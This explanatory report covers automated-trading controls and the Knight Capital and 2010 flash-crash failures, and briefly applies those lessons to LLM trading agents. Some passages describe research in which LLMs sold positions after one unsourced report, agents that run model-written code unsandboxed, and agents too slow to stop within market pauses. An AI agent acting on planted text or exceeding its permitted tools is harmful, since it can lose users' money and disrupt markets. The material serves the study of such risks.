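# What Runaway Trading Algorithms Teach About AI Agents That Handle Money

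## How automated trading works and where it can be stopped

Automated trading is the use of software to choose, time or place orders in a financial market without a person approving each one. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), published by the futures industry's trade association, FIA, dates its spread to the 2000s, after screens replaced trading floors in the 1990s. Most of this software does routine work reliably. But a few failures have cost firms hundreds of millions of dollars or made whole markets fall within minutes, and regulators responded with order limits, trading halts, reversed trades and prosecutions.

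Those responses matter again because a new kind of software now handles money. A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. An LLM agent is an LLM that can use software tools to place trades or make payments. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that traded their users' own cryptocurrency in early 2026. Whether the older controls would restrain such agents depends a good deal on the stage of an order at which each control acts.

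### The path of an order

Suppose an investment fund wants to sell 50,000 shares of a company that trades near $20. Offering them all at once would push the price down, so the fund gives the full order, called the parent order, to a broker's execution program. The program splits it into smaller child orders and sends them out over minutes or hours. A simple program might sell a fixed percentage of recent volume. At 5%, if 10,000 shares traded in the last minute, it would offer 500 in the next. Splitting on a large scale is routine. Beason and Wahal (2020) studied four standard programs from one large provider and counted 300 million child orders from 2.3 million parents, or about 130 each.

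The child orders leave through the broker's gateway, the system that connects the broker to the exchanges. A small investor's order takes much the same route but isn't split. According to *How Online Stock Trading Works* (2024) by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, the broker checks the order against the law and its own policies, then either fills it from its own holdings or sends it to an exchange, an alternative trading venue or a wholesale dealer.

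At the exchange the order meets the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. As the investor guide *Types of Orders* explains, a limit order names the worst price its owner will accept, while a market order names no price and trades immediately at whatever is available. A small invented book might look like this:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
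| $20.05 | | 500 |
| $20.03 | | 600 |
| $20.02 | | 200 |
| $20.00 | 300 | |
| $19.99 | 500 | |
| $19.97 | 400 | |
| $19.50 | 1,000 | |
| $19.00 | 1,000 | |

Orders at the best price trade first, and among orders at the same price, the oldest trades first. A market order to sell 500 shares therefore takes the 300 at $20.00 and then 200 of those at $19.99, for an average of $19.996. A market order to sell 2,000 would push the price down to $19.50 and average about $19.79. The price would fall that far because the book is thin, even with no bad news about the company, so the fund's program sends 500 shares at a time and waits for new buyers.

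Many of the standing offers come from market makers, who offer both to buy and to sell, hope to earn the gap between the two prices (two cents here) and try not to hold much stock. High-frequency traders often do something similar at far greater speed, though the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) notes that the term has no precise legal definition. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) had to create their own definition for *The Flash Crash*, a study of trading in a stock-index future. They looked for accounts that traded a lot but held little, both during the day and at its end, and found 195. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the other 179 as market makers. On three ordinary days, those 16 accounts made up about 34% of trading volume. Because both groups keep their holdings small, neither can absorb a very large sale for long.

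A trade fixes the price, but money and shares move later. First, a clearing house steps in between buyer and seller and takes responsibility for completing the deal, as described in *The Lifecycle of a Trade* by DTCC, which runs clearing and settlement for US stocks. Settlement, the official exchange of shares for cash, comes next. Since May 2024, most US securities have settled one business day after the trade, according to *New “T+1” Settlement Cycle*, a bulletin from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets.

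### Five places where a control can act

Somebody can intervene inside the program, at the broker's gateway, at the exchange, after the trade, or in court.

The people who build a program know what its orders are for, so they can set the tightest checks. FIA recommends, for example, a cap on how many times a strategy may trade and re-enter the market by itself. Once a strategy reaches the cap, it stays off until an authorised person turns it back on. However, a fault in the program may also disable a check built into it.

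The Market Access Rule (SEC Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010, requires US brokers to check orders at the gateway. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explain that a broker must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, fall outside sensible limits on price or size, or look like duplicates. The rule applies whether a person or a computer produced the order. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep "direct and exclusive" control of these checks, so customers cannot loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule. The rule does not cover futures, so it would not have applied to the program that sold stock-index futures during the crash of May 2010.

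Checking orders one at a time also fails to catch a program that sends too many of them. If the broker's cap is 5,000 shares per order, each of the fund's 500-share child orders passes, and so would the thousandth one from a program that should have stopped at a hundred. The good practices listed in FINRA's *Market Access Rule* therefore include a running check on how far the child orders of one parent have together moved the price since the first one went out.

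The exchange is the only party that sees everyone's orders, but it knows little about their purpose. It can reject orders with prices far from the market, cap order sizes or pause trading. Exchange rulebooks also typically let it cancel completed trades at clearly erroneous prices within a set time. FIA prefers that the exchange correct the price and let the trade stand, because someone who bought at $19.00 through another trader's mistake may already have sold the shares, and cancelling the purchase would leave that person owing shares they no longer have.

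Courts act last, often years later. A court can decide who bears the loss and punish the people responsible, but it acts too late to stop an order. Its rulings affect the market by influencing what other firms build afterward.

### What each control does to a position

The controls that stop a trading program differ in who triggers them and in what happens to the shares or contracts the account already holds.

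| Control | Who or what triggers it | Speed | Effect on existing positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Software, at a threshold that the trading firm, broker or exchange chose beforehand | Before the order reaches the market | None; it refuses new orders |
| Warning | Software raises it, a person decides | As long as the person takes | None; the order goes ahead if the person dismisses it |
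| Kill switch | The trading firm, broker or exchange, usually by a person's decision | Immediate after the decision | None; it blocks new orders and usually cancels outstanding ones |
| Trading halt | The exchange, usually by an automatic rule | Seconds after a sharp price move | Freezes them; nobody can sell until trading resumes |
| Stop-loss order | The market price, at a level the investor chose | As soon as the price gets there | Sells them at whatever price the book offers |

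Hard limits and warnings can look alike on a broker's list of controls. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* describes firms whose "soft" blocks produced warnings but let the orders through, when the rule required hard blocks. A stricter soft block, which holds the order until an employee releases it and records why, is better but still depends on the employee.

A kill switch leaves a firm holding everything the program has bought, which someone then has to sell, so some versions still accept orders that reduce risk. FIA treats the switch as a last resort and suggests that it may be redundant where the trading firm, the broker and the exchange all have adequate limits. That is true if the limits are right, but FINRA's examiners have found brokers that set thresholds at unreasonable levels or left whole order types out of their checks. An independent switch is useful because someone has probably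 set a limit badly.

Trading halts last from a few seconds on some futures exchanges to several minutes. For US stocks, the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan keeps each price within a moving band and pauses trading for five minutes when quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

Unlike the other controls, which prevent or delay a sale, a stop-loss order adds one, so it can protect one account while making a price fall worse for all the others. In the invented book after the 2,000-share sale, the last trade was at $19.50 and there are buyers for only 200 more shares at that price. An investor's stop-loss on 500 shares, with its trigger at $19.60, now turns into a market order. It sells 200 shares at $19.50 and 300 at $19.00, for an average of $19.20, and the new low may trigger the next investor's stop-loss. This happened in 2010. The regulators' account that Kirilenko and colleagues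 quote describes small investors' stop-loss orders meeting few buyers and pushing prices down further.

### Three kinds of failure

A program can depart from its purpose, as Knight Capital's order router did in August 2012 when it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

A program can also follow its instructions exactly when those instructions don't account for the effect of its own trades. The 2010 sell program followed its instructions to sell 75,000 futures contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", in the words of the regulators' report.

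A program can also make money by forbidden means. In spoofing, a trader who wants to buy at a lower price places large sell orders without intending to trade on them. When other sellers lower their prices in response, the trader buys from them and cancels the large orders.

Knight's router was built to deliver orders to the market. The 2010 sell program was carrying out a hedge, a trade that offsets possible losses on something the fund already owns, and its target was a rate of selling. Neither was maximising profit. Of these cases, only spoofing resembles a profit-seeking system gone wrong, and even there people choose the method and write it into the program.

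A control that works on one kind of failure can be useless against another. A hard limit on total orders or positions would catch a runaway router, because the quantities are wrong. The same limit may well allow a large sale that the customer intends, which calls for a price condition in the program's instructions or a market-wide pause. A spoofer's orders can fall within every limit on size and price. The problem is the plan to cancel them, and the usual remedies are surveillance after the fact and prosecution.

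### How LLM agents differ from trading programs

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) contrasts LLM agents with classic algorithmic trading, in which an engine executes rules written in advance. An LLM agent works in a loop. It takes in information, reasons about it in words, uses a tool, looks at the result and starts again.

Much of that information is ordinary text. Classic programs can also use news, but usually after other software has reduced it to a score or keyword. An LLM reads the headline itself, and anyone can write a headline. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three LLMs a stock position and one unsourced report that the company was under investigation. Two of the models sold every time, and the third sold in 77% of cases.

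LLM agents are also slow. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular academic design in which several LLM roles confer before each trade, at more than 240 seconds per decision in its fastest configuration. They put ordinary algorithmic trading at under a tenth of a second and high-frequency trading at under a ten-thousandth. Conferring explains only part of the delay. *Agentic Trading* (2026) reports that even a lightweight LLM needs hundreds of milliseconds, which is too long for high-frequency trading. A slow agent gives a human supervisor some time between decisions, but an agent that has to reason before it stops is also slow to stop. A market pause of a few seconds would end long before TradingAgents finished one decision.

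LLM agents also behave less repeatably than classic trading programs. Barton and colleagues replayed 280 recorded market situations three times each, with the option of not trading removed. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, changed what it traded or in which direction in 35% of them, and two models of the Qwen family did so in roughly 90 to 95%. These changes had no measurable cost, and more than one trade can satisfy a loosely worded strategy, so a different answer is not necessarily worse. But the variation weakens testing, because an LLM agent has to pass a test many times before the result means much, whereas a classic program that passes once will normally pass again.

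Finally, an LLM agent has no built-in list of possible actions. With a web browser or permission to run code, it can attempt anything those tools allow. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven academic designs and found two that run model-written code directly on the operator's computer rather than in a sealed-off environment. A developer can add a list of permitted actions. In the first of the two systems that Barton and colleagues studied, an agent could take only one of three actions each turn: buy, sell or observe.

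Some designs keep the LLM out of live trading. In *Trade in Minutes! Rationality-Driven Agentic System for Quantitative Financial Trading* (2025), LLMs analyse the market and write a trading program, which then runs without them. Any mistake the LLM made is then in ordinary code, and the program is subject to the same gateway checks and position limits as other trading programs.

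## Knight Capital, August 2012: a router without an automatic stop

Gateway checks and position limits protect a firm only if they can stop an order. Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares, had both, but neither stopped its order router on the morning of 1 August 2012. The router bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for during 45 minutes of trading, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from the order that settled the SEC's investigation, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court has tested them.

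### A reused flag and a missed server

Knight's router, SMARS, received parent orders from Knight's other systems and sent child orders to the exchanges to fill them. One of its old functions, Power Peg, counted shares as the child orders traded and stopped sending more once the count reached the size of the parent. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an incoming order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the share counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it, and did not retest Power Peg afterward. After the move, Power Peg no longer had a working count to stop it from sending child orders once the parent was filled.

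For seven years this did no visible harm. Then Knight wrote new router code to let its customers take part in the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders that was due to start on 1 August 2012. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and the code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes/no marker that determines which function handles an order. A "yes" selected the retail program on a server with the new code, but still selected Power Peg on a server with the old code.

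Reusing the flag was therefore safe only if all eight SMARS servers received the new code. Knight installed it in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one server. A second technician might well have caught the mistake, but Knight had no written procedure requiring one to check the router. Other groups in the firm did have written procedures for deploying code.

Knight had one more chance to catch the mistake before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August. From about 8:01, while SMARS was handling some orders for pre-market trading, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees, about one a minute until the open. The emails referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so the message might have led someone who knew the router to investigate. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and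 staff generally did not review them when they arrived. The SEC counts them as a missed opportunity. That seems fair, though they were closer to log entries than warnings because nobody was expected to read them.

### 212 orders and 4 million trades

When the market opened, seven servers handled the retail orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. If a customer wanted to buy 300 shares, a working router would send child orders until 300 shares had traded and then stop. The eighth server would buy the 300 shares and keep sending orders for more. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

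Only 212 parent orders went through the faulty code. They produced about 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per parent order, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, having sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

Trading on this scale moved prices, mostly against Knight. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%. Other investors who traded then got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, depending on whether they were buying or selling.

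Knight's engineers searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The fault was in the old code, so orders that still carried the flag then activated Power Peg on those seven servers as well. The engineers' guess was reasonable, because the trouble began on the first morning the new code was in use, and undoing the latest change is a normal first step. But going back to an earlier version of a program is safe only if that version can handle the orders now coming in. Knight would also have had to stop the flagged orders or disconnect the router.

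### The controls Knight had

Knight checked for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled some customer orders internally, all of which came before SMARS. The 212 parent orders were genuine, so they passed these checks, and SMARS generated the surplus orders only afterwards. Knight had very few checks between SMARS and the market.

It did have a price cap, which limited a parent order, and so its child orders, to prices within 9.5% of the best available quote when SMARS received the parent. However, the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the open and were meant for the opening auction, which included all 212. Even without that exemption, the cap would have prevented only part of the damage. The SEC singles out 37 stocks that moved by more than 10%, so in most of the 154 stocks the surplus orders would probably have stayed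 inside the cap.

The trades landed in an account called the 33 Account, which had a position limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected the limit to any software, so nothing refused orders or raised an alert when the account went over it. The final positions were more than three thousand times the limit. Among other things, the account held trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order, which is what Power Peg was producing. Because these trades came from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new positions were coming from.

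Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, was a screen that showed positions after trades had taken place. Senior staff saw large positions building in the 33 Account at the open, but Knight had no link between noticing a problem and stopping it. PMON did not send alerts or display the limits, so whoever was looking had to remember that the maximum was $2 million. It also lagged when volume was heavy, and its figures were wrong that morning.

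Written instructions could have supplied that link. Knight had no procedure for a serious incident and left the matter largely to its technology team, which tried to repair the router while it was connected to the market. The SEC concluded that the team needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Such guidance may have been the cheapest of the missing controls. The router, SMARS, carried at least 1% of all trading in US listed shares, and an engineer who disconnected it without authority could be blamed if the alarm turned out to be false. Without a rule, it is safer for the engineer to look for the bug first, even though this exposes the firm to further losses.

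Knight knew how to build an automatic stop. According to a footnote in the order, one of its trading groups had some strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Perhaps nobody thought the router needed a similar stop, because it was only supposed to deliver other people's orders without taking any risk of its own.

### What a connected limit would have done

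The long and short positions add up to about $6.65 billion. Over 45 minutes, that averages roughly $2.5 million a second. If Knight had connected the 33 Account's $2 million limit to order entry, so that the software refused further orders once the account reached the limit, the router would have stopped in about a second.

A limit much looser than $2 million would also have worked, and might have been more practical for a firm of Knight's size. The 33 Account received odds and ends from all over the business, and a major broker won't keep a limit for long if it shuts the firm down on an ordinary busy day. Knight's loss was about 7% of its positions, and applying that percentage to other limits gives a rough estimate of what each would have saved.

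| Limit connected to order entry | Time until it stops the router | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

These figures assume that the positions grew at a steady rate, which they almost certainly did not. Power Peg ran on one server at first and on more later, so the early rate was probably lower. At a tenth of the average rate, reaching the $2 million limit would have taken eight seconds. The loss column is likely too high for the smaller limits, because a small position moves prices less. But the losses could also be too low, because Knight was making about 1,500 trades a second, and orders already on their way to an exchange could carry a position past its limit. A limit can avoid this by counting outstanding orders as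 though they had already traded. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not count outstanding orders, which the SEC criticised.

None of these adjustments changes the result much. Even the $500 million limit would have saved more than nine-tenths of the money, without anyone needing to diagnose the problem in the first few minutes. The engineers could then have looked for the bug with the router switched off, when a wrong guess about the seven servers would have lost no money.

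The SEC also described a tighter control, which compares the orders leaving the router with the orders that entered it. If a parent order is for 300 shares and the child orders have already bought 300, the next child order is a mistake, whatever its price or size. This check doesn't require anyone to decide how large a total is too large. But it has to run outside the router's own code, because Power Peg's counter did much the same job inside the router, and Knight broke it in 2005 while working on something else.

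The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), published 21 months before the incident, had already illustrated the danger with a similar calculation. In its example, a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the firm has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Knight took longer than two minutes to stop its router.

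### The Market Access Rule, clause by clause

The SEC used that calculation in its case for the Market Access Rule. It was most worried about "naked" access, in which a broker lets a customer send orders to an exchange under the broker's identity without any checks, but the rule also covers a broker's own trading. Brokers had to comply from 14 July 2011, or from 30 November for certain requirements, so the whole rule had been in force for eight months when Knight's router failed. The wording below follows the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), and the last column gives the SEC's findings.

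| Clause | What the broker must do | What Knight had |
|---|---|---|
| (b) Written system | Establish, document and maintain controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks | An incomplete description of its controls; no written procedures for deploying router code or handling an incident |
| (c)(1)(i) Capital thresholds | Reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold | No firm-wide threshold with a link to order entry |
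| (c)(1)(ii) Erroneous orders | Reject orders outside sensible limits on price or size, singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates | Checks before the router, no adequate ones after it |
| (e)(1) Review | Review the effectiveness of the controls at least once a year | Reviews that never considered a malfunction in the router |
| (e)(2) Certification | Have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

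Both financial clauses call for *rejecting* orders, so a screen like PMON cannot satisfy them however closely someone watches it. The phrase "over a short period of time" in the second clause matters because a check on single orders would have passed most of what Power Peg sent. Clause (c)(2) covers legal checks, such as limiting who may use the trading systems. Many of the router's orders were short sales for which Knight had not arranged to borrow the shares, and the SEC charged those under separate short-selling rules.

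Knight did review its controls under the rule's review clause. Before the July 2011 deadline, its compliance staff concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, a process that would not reveal a missing control. The list also omitted the desk that ran Knight's lead market making until July 2012, although that desk had suffered erroneous trades in the months before.

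Knight also had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery, the same desk mistakenly kept using the test data when trading began on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a line to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could also send orders by mistake, or what would stop them. When the SEC (2013) announced the Knight settlement, Daniel Hawke, who led its market abuse unit, said brokers must ask of every component "what would happen if the component malfunctions".

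The chief executive's certificate did not help either. The word "processes" was a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice, but correct wording would not have changed what happened on 1 August. Eight senior employees had already signed a similar statement, and all of them believed that Knight complied. A certificate of this kind relies on what people lower in the firm believe, and at Knight that belief was based on reviews that had addressed the wrong question.

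Some of the SEC's findings go beyond the text of the rule, which says nothing specific about a second technician, unused code or when to disconnect. The law firm WilmerHale made this point to its clients in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. It added that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule and that several findings resembled Regulation SCI, a separate proposal on the reliability of trading systems that would not have applied to every broker. Knight could therefore have complained, with some justification, that it learned of certain duties only when it was penalized, but the capital threshold was not one of them because it is in the rule's text.

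### The penalty and the loss

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its trading loss, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty came more than 14 months after the incident, which had left Knight seriously short of capital. By then, Knight had merged with the trading firm GETCO to form a new company. The loss was a far stronger incentive for Knight than the penalty, which can have added little to it.

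Possible losses motivate a firm to improve its controls only if the firm expects them. A second technician costs money every time the firm installs new code, whereas a $460 million failure may never come, and before August 2012 nobody at Knight seems to have thought it possible. Even the $7.5 million loss of October 2011 led only to a narrow repair. A regulator that checks a firm's controls can penalize weak ones before a disaster. Such penalties also matter more when the firm escapes most of the cost of its own mistake, as happened in the two best-known cases that followed.

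### Whether the rule worked afterward

Enforcement cases show how controls fail but provide very little evidence of how often they succeed, because a limit that stops a bad order produces no case. With that caveat, the failures after Knight have much in common.

On 20 August 2013, a year after Knight's failure and two months before the SEC's order on it, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to US exchanges in less than an hour. The bank had a system that matched its own trading interest against customers' orders. According to *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a legal commentary by SEC Actions, Goldman's side was supposed to stay inside the system until a customer order arrived. A configuration error turned it into live orders, all priced at $1 regardless of what the option was worth. About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the market opening.

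Knight's router lacked the kind of automatic block that Goldman had, which cut off outgoing options orders when messages went out too fast. The block worked, but according to the SEC (2015), an employee then lifted it. According to SEC Actions, staff lifted it repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterward, under policies that the people responsible did not fully understand. If one employee can remove a hard limit under pressure, it protects a firm no better than a warning they can dismiss.

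Goldman's price checks were also much wider before the open than during the day, and the SEC found that the daytime settings would have caught thousands of the $1 orders. Knight's price cap had a similar gap because it didn't apply to orders for the opening auction. The SEC found another fault at Goldman that was unrelated to the incident but resembled Knight's. The bank calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to shut off orders if it exceeded its threshold. At Knight's average rate, a firm would build up about $4.4 billion of positions between calculations.

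Goldman could have lost $500 million, but the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades, which reduced the loss to $38 million, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). The loss was more than five times the $7 million penalty.

Merrill Lynch had hard limits, but they were so high that very large orders could pass without anyone lifting them. Before the rule, the firm's risk controls had not covered all of its stock orders. To comply, it introduced four checks, on the number of shares in an order, its value, its price and whether it was a duplicate. But the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) cites a limit of 5 million shares per order in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, which would have let through an order equal to three months of normal trading.

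The SEC blamed these settings for at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. In the worst one, a share price fell by 99% and recovered within seconds. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* describes two of the mistakes. In September 2012 a trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market all at once, though the customer wanted it spread over the day, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In April 2013 the firm used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99%. Both orders were far below 5 million shares. During the investigation Merrill cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000, which would have blocked both orders.

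Like Knight, Merrill had reviewed its controls and confirmed that they were working as expected, but had not asked whether the thresholds would ever stop anything. Its controls against erroneous orders were inadequate at various times from 14 July 2011, when brokers first had to comply, until October 2014, according to the exchanges' announcement, *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million*. By then the SEC's account of Knight had been public for a full year, but it had not been enough to make another large broker check its thresholds.

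One likely reason is that Merrill's errors cost it little. Its parent company, Bank of America, told InvestmentNews that the exchanges had cancelled the erroneous trades in most instances and that it knew of no client who had been harmed (*SEC fines Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for lapses causing mini-flash crashes*). If so, the penalties of $12.5 million from the SEC and $3 million from the exchanges may have been Merrill's main cost. In a case like this, most of the incentive to prevent errors has to come from penalties rather than market losses.

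More recent penalties for similar faults have been much smaller. In *FINRA fines GTS Securities for failing to prevent entry of erroneous orders*, FX News Group reports that from October 2019 to at least January 2022, the trading firm had no written policy on when staff could override or disable a market access control. A similar gap undid Goldman's block. The $100,000 fine also covered a badly set price limit.

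The broker TD Securities (USA) is harder to excuse. One of its controls limited each order to 500% of the stock's average daily volume, so a single order could equal five days of normal trading. The firm later reduced the limit to 30%. Until July 2025 it also had no adequate system for reviewing traders' decisions to override soft blocks, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*, which dates the firm's various failings from November 2021 to April 2026. Its predecessor, Cowen, had settled with four regulatory bodies over the same two problems in September 2023 and told them that it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, but FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* recounts that the problems remained. The new fine was $85,000, or $225,000 together with a related matter, which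 may be less than a broker of any size would spend on fixing its controls.

FINRA's examiners still find similar faults at other firms, and most of these faults would have been familiar in 2012. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists unreasonable thresholds, order types left out of the controls, and credit limits that brokers raise during the day without recording why and with no procedure for lowering them again. It also describes brokers that run several separate control systems and never add up what one customer is doing across all of them, which could hide a runaway program even if each system had a sensible limit.

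This evidence suggests the rule has been fairly effective at getting brokers to install automatic limits, but much less effective at getting them to choose useful numbers. The phrase "reasonably designed" leaves the numbers to the broker, which makes sense because 50,000 shares is a trivial order in one stock and a week's trading in another. But traders and customers complain the same day if a limit is too tight, while a limit that is too loose causes no trouble until something goes wrong. A broker could find out sooner whether its limits were too loose by testing them against a simulated runaway program, such as one that repeats every order a thousand times.

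## The flash crash of May 2010 and the five-second pause

Limits that would catch a runaway program do little to stop a very large order that the customer intends to place. An investment company placed such an order on 6 May 2010. US share prices fell by about 5% within minutes and then recovered nearly all of the loss, with no news to explain either move. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 1,000 points at its lowest point.

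The steep fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract was then worth about $55,000. That September, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published the official account. They traced the crash to one automated sale in a market already short of buyers. Others have disputed that explanation, but people disagree much less about the order of events.

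### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Investors were already nervous about the Greek debt crisis, and by 2:30 p.m. Eastern the Dow was down about 2.5%. Many traders had cut back. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official report, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started its program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the company had taken five hours to make a sale at least as large, placing some of the orders by hand.

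The first buyers included high-frequency traders, who built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit when two prices for much the same thing drift apart, also bought E-minis and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that holds them. This spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of their contracts to reduce their holdings, and the E-mini fell about 3%.

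After that, the high-frequency traders traded largely with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment CME's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The sell program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. Many individual stocks were still falling after the E-mini turned, but by 3:08 the E-mini and most shares were back near their earlier prices. Kirilenko and colleagues put the E-mini's fall at 5.1% in 13 minutes and its rise at 6.4% in the next 23 minutes.

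### A target that stopped measuring buyers

Selling a fixed share of volume is sensible on an ordinary day. A large sale moves the price less when many other people are trading, so volume is a convenient stand-in for the number of willing buyers. The company presumably wanted to sell no faster than the market could absorb, and it told the program to keep pace with volume. Once traders began passing the same contracts back and forth, keeping pace with volume no longer meant selling at a rate the market could absorb.

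If 10,000 contracts trade in a minute, a program selling at 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 in the next. If volume then rises to 80,000 a minute only because fast traders are buying from and selling to each other, the program sells 7,200 a minute, eight times as many, although there are no new buyers who want to keep the contracts. An eightfold rise is realistic, since Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

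The program's own sales also count toward volume, which creates a feedback loop. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post on the official report, gives this loop as the short explanation of the crash. Its strength depends on how many times each contract changes hands. Say that other investors trade a steady 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells trades *k* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. Then:

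sales next minute = 0.09 × (10,000 + *k* × sales this minute)

| Times each contract trades (*k*) | Where the program's selling rate settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 989 a minute |
| 5 | 1,636 a minute |
| 10 | 9,000 a minute |
| 12 | Nowhere; it rises every minute until the order is complete |

If each contract trades only once, the loop adds about 10% to the selling rate and does no harm. Above roughly 11 trades per contract (1 divided by 0.09), the rate grows without limit. The rule's stability therefore depends on what other traders do, and a test on ordinary days could easily miss the danger. Nobody can calculate *k* from the published figures, because other people were selling too. But the high-frequency traders made 27,000 trades for a net change of 200 contracts, which suggests that *k* could have been high for short periods.

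This could happen without anyone inflating the volume on purpose. The program kept following volume after it had stopped measuring what the programmer wanted it to measure. The regulators drew the same lesson, that high volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity", meaning the ease of trading without moving the price.

Either of two extra instructions would have helped. With a cap of 1,000 contracts a minute, the program would have sold at most about 13,500 before the pause, instead of about 35,000. A price condition could have suspended the sale after a fall of, say, 1%. Both carry a real risk, because a fund that waits remains exposed to the falling market it is trying to hedge against, but the company had accepted a five-hour sale once before.

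The exchange was badly placed to make this correction. CME Group, which owns the exchange, said its credit controls, order-size limits and price checks all worked as designed that day. That is believable, but such checks would not reject the program's small, genuine orders, and other traders did not know how large the parent order was.

### The dispute over causes

In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that "there was no one culprit". Since then, the debate has mostly been about how much each suspected cause contributed.

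CME Group defended the seller the day after the official report came out. It said the program made less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, and that it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. The program's target was 9%, and its one-minute delay may explain part of the gap. If volume doubles every minute, 9% of the previous minute's volume is only 4.5% of the current minute's.

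But share of volume is a poor measure of blame, just as it was a poor target, because much of the volume came from traders who bought and sold again within seconds. It is better to compare the program with investors who were building or cutting a position, whom the regulators called fundamental buyers and sellers. From 2:32 to 2:45, according to FOW's summary, fundamental sellers sold about 80,000 contracts net and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. The program accounted for 35,000 of the sales. Without it, the other sellers' 45,000 would have been less than the 50,000 bought. This estimate is rough, because some people probably sold in response to the fall and others bought because prices were low. Still, it suggests that the program contributed to the fall.

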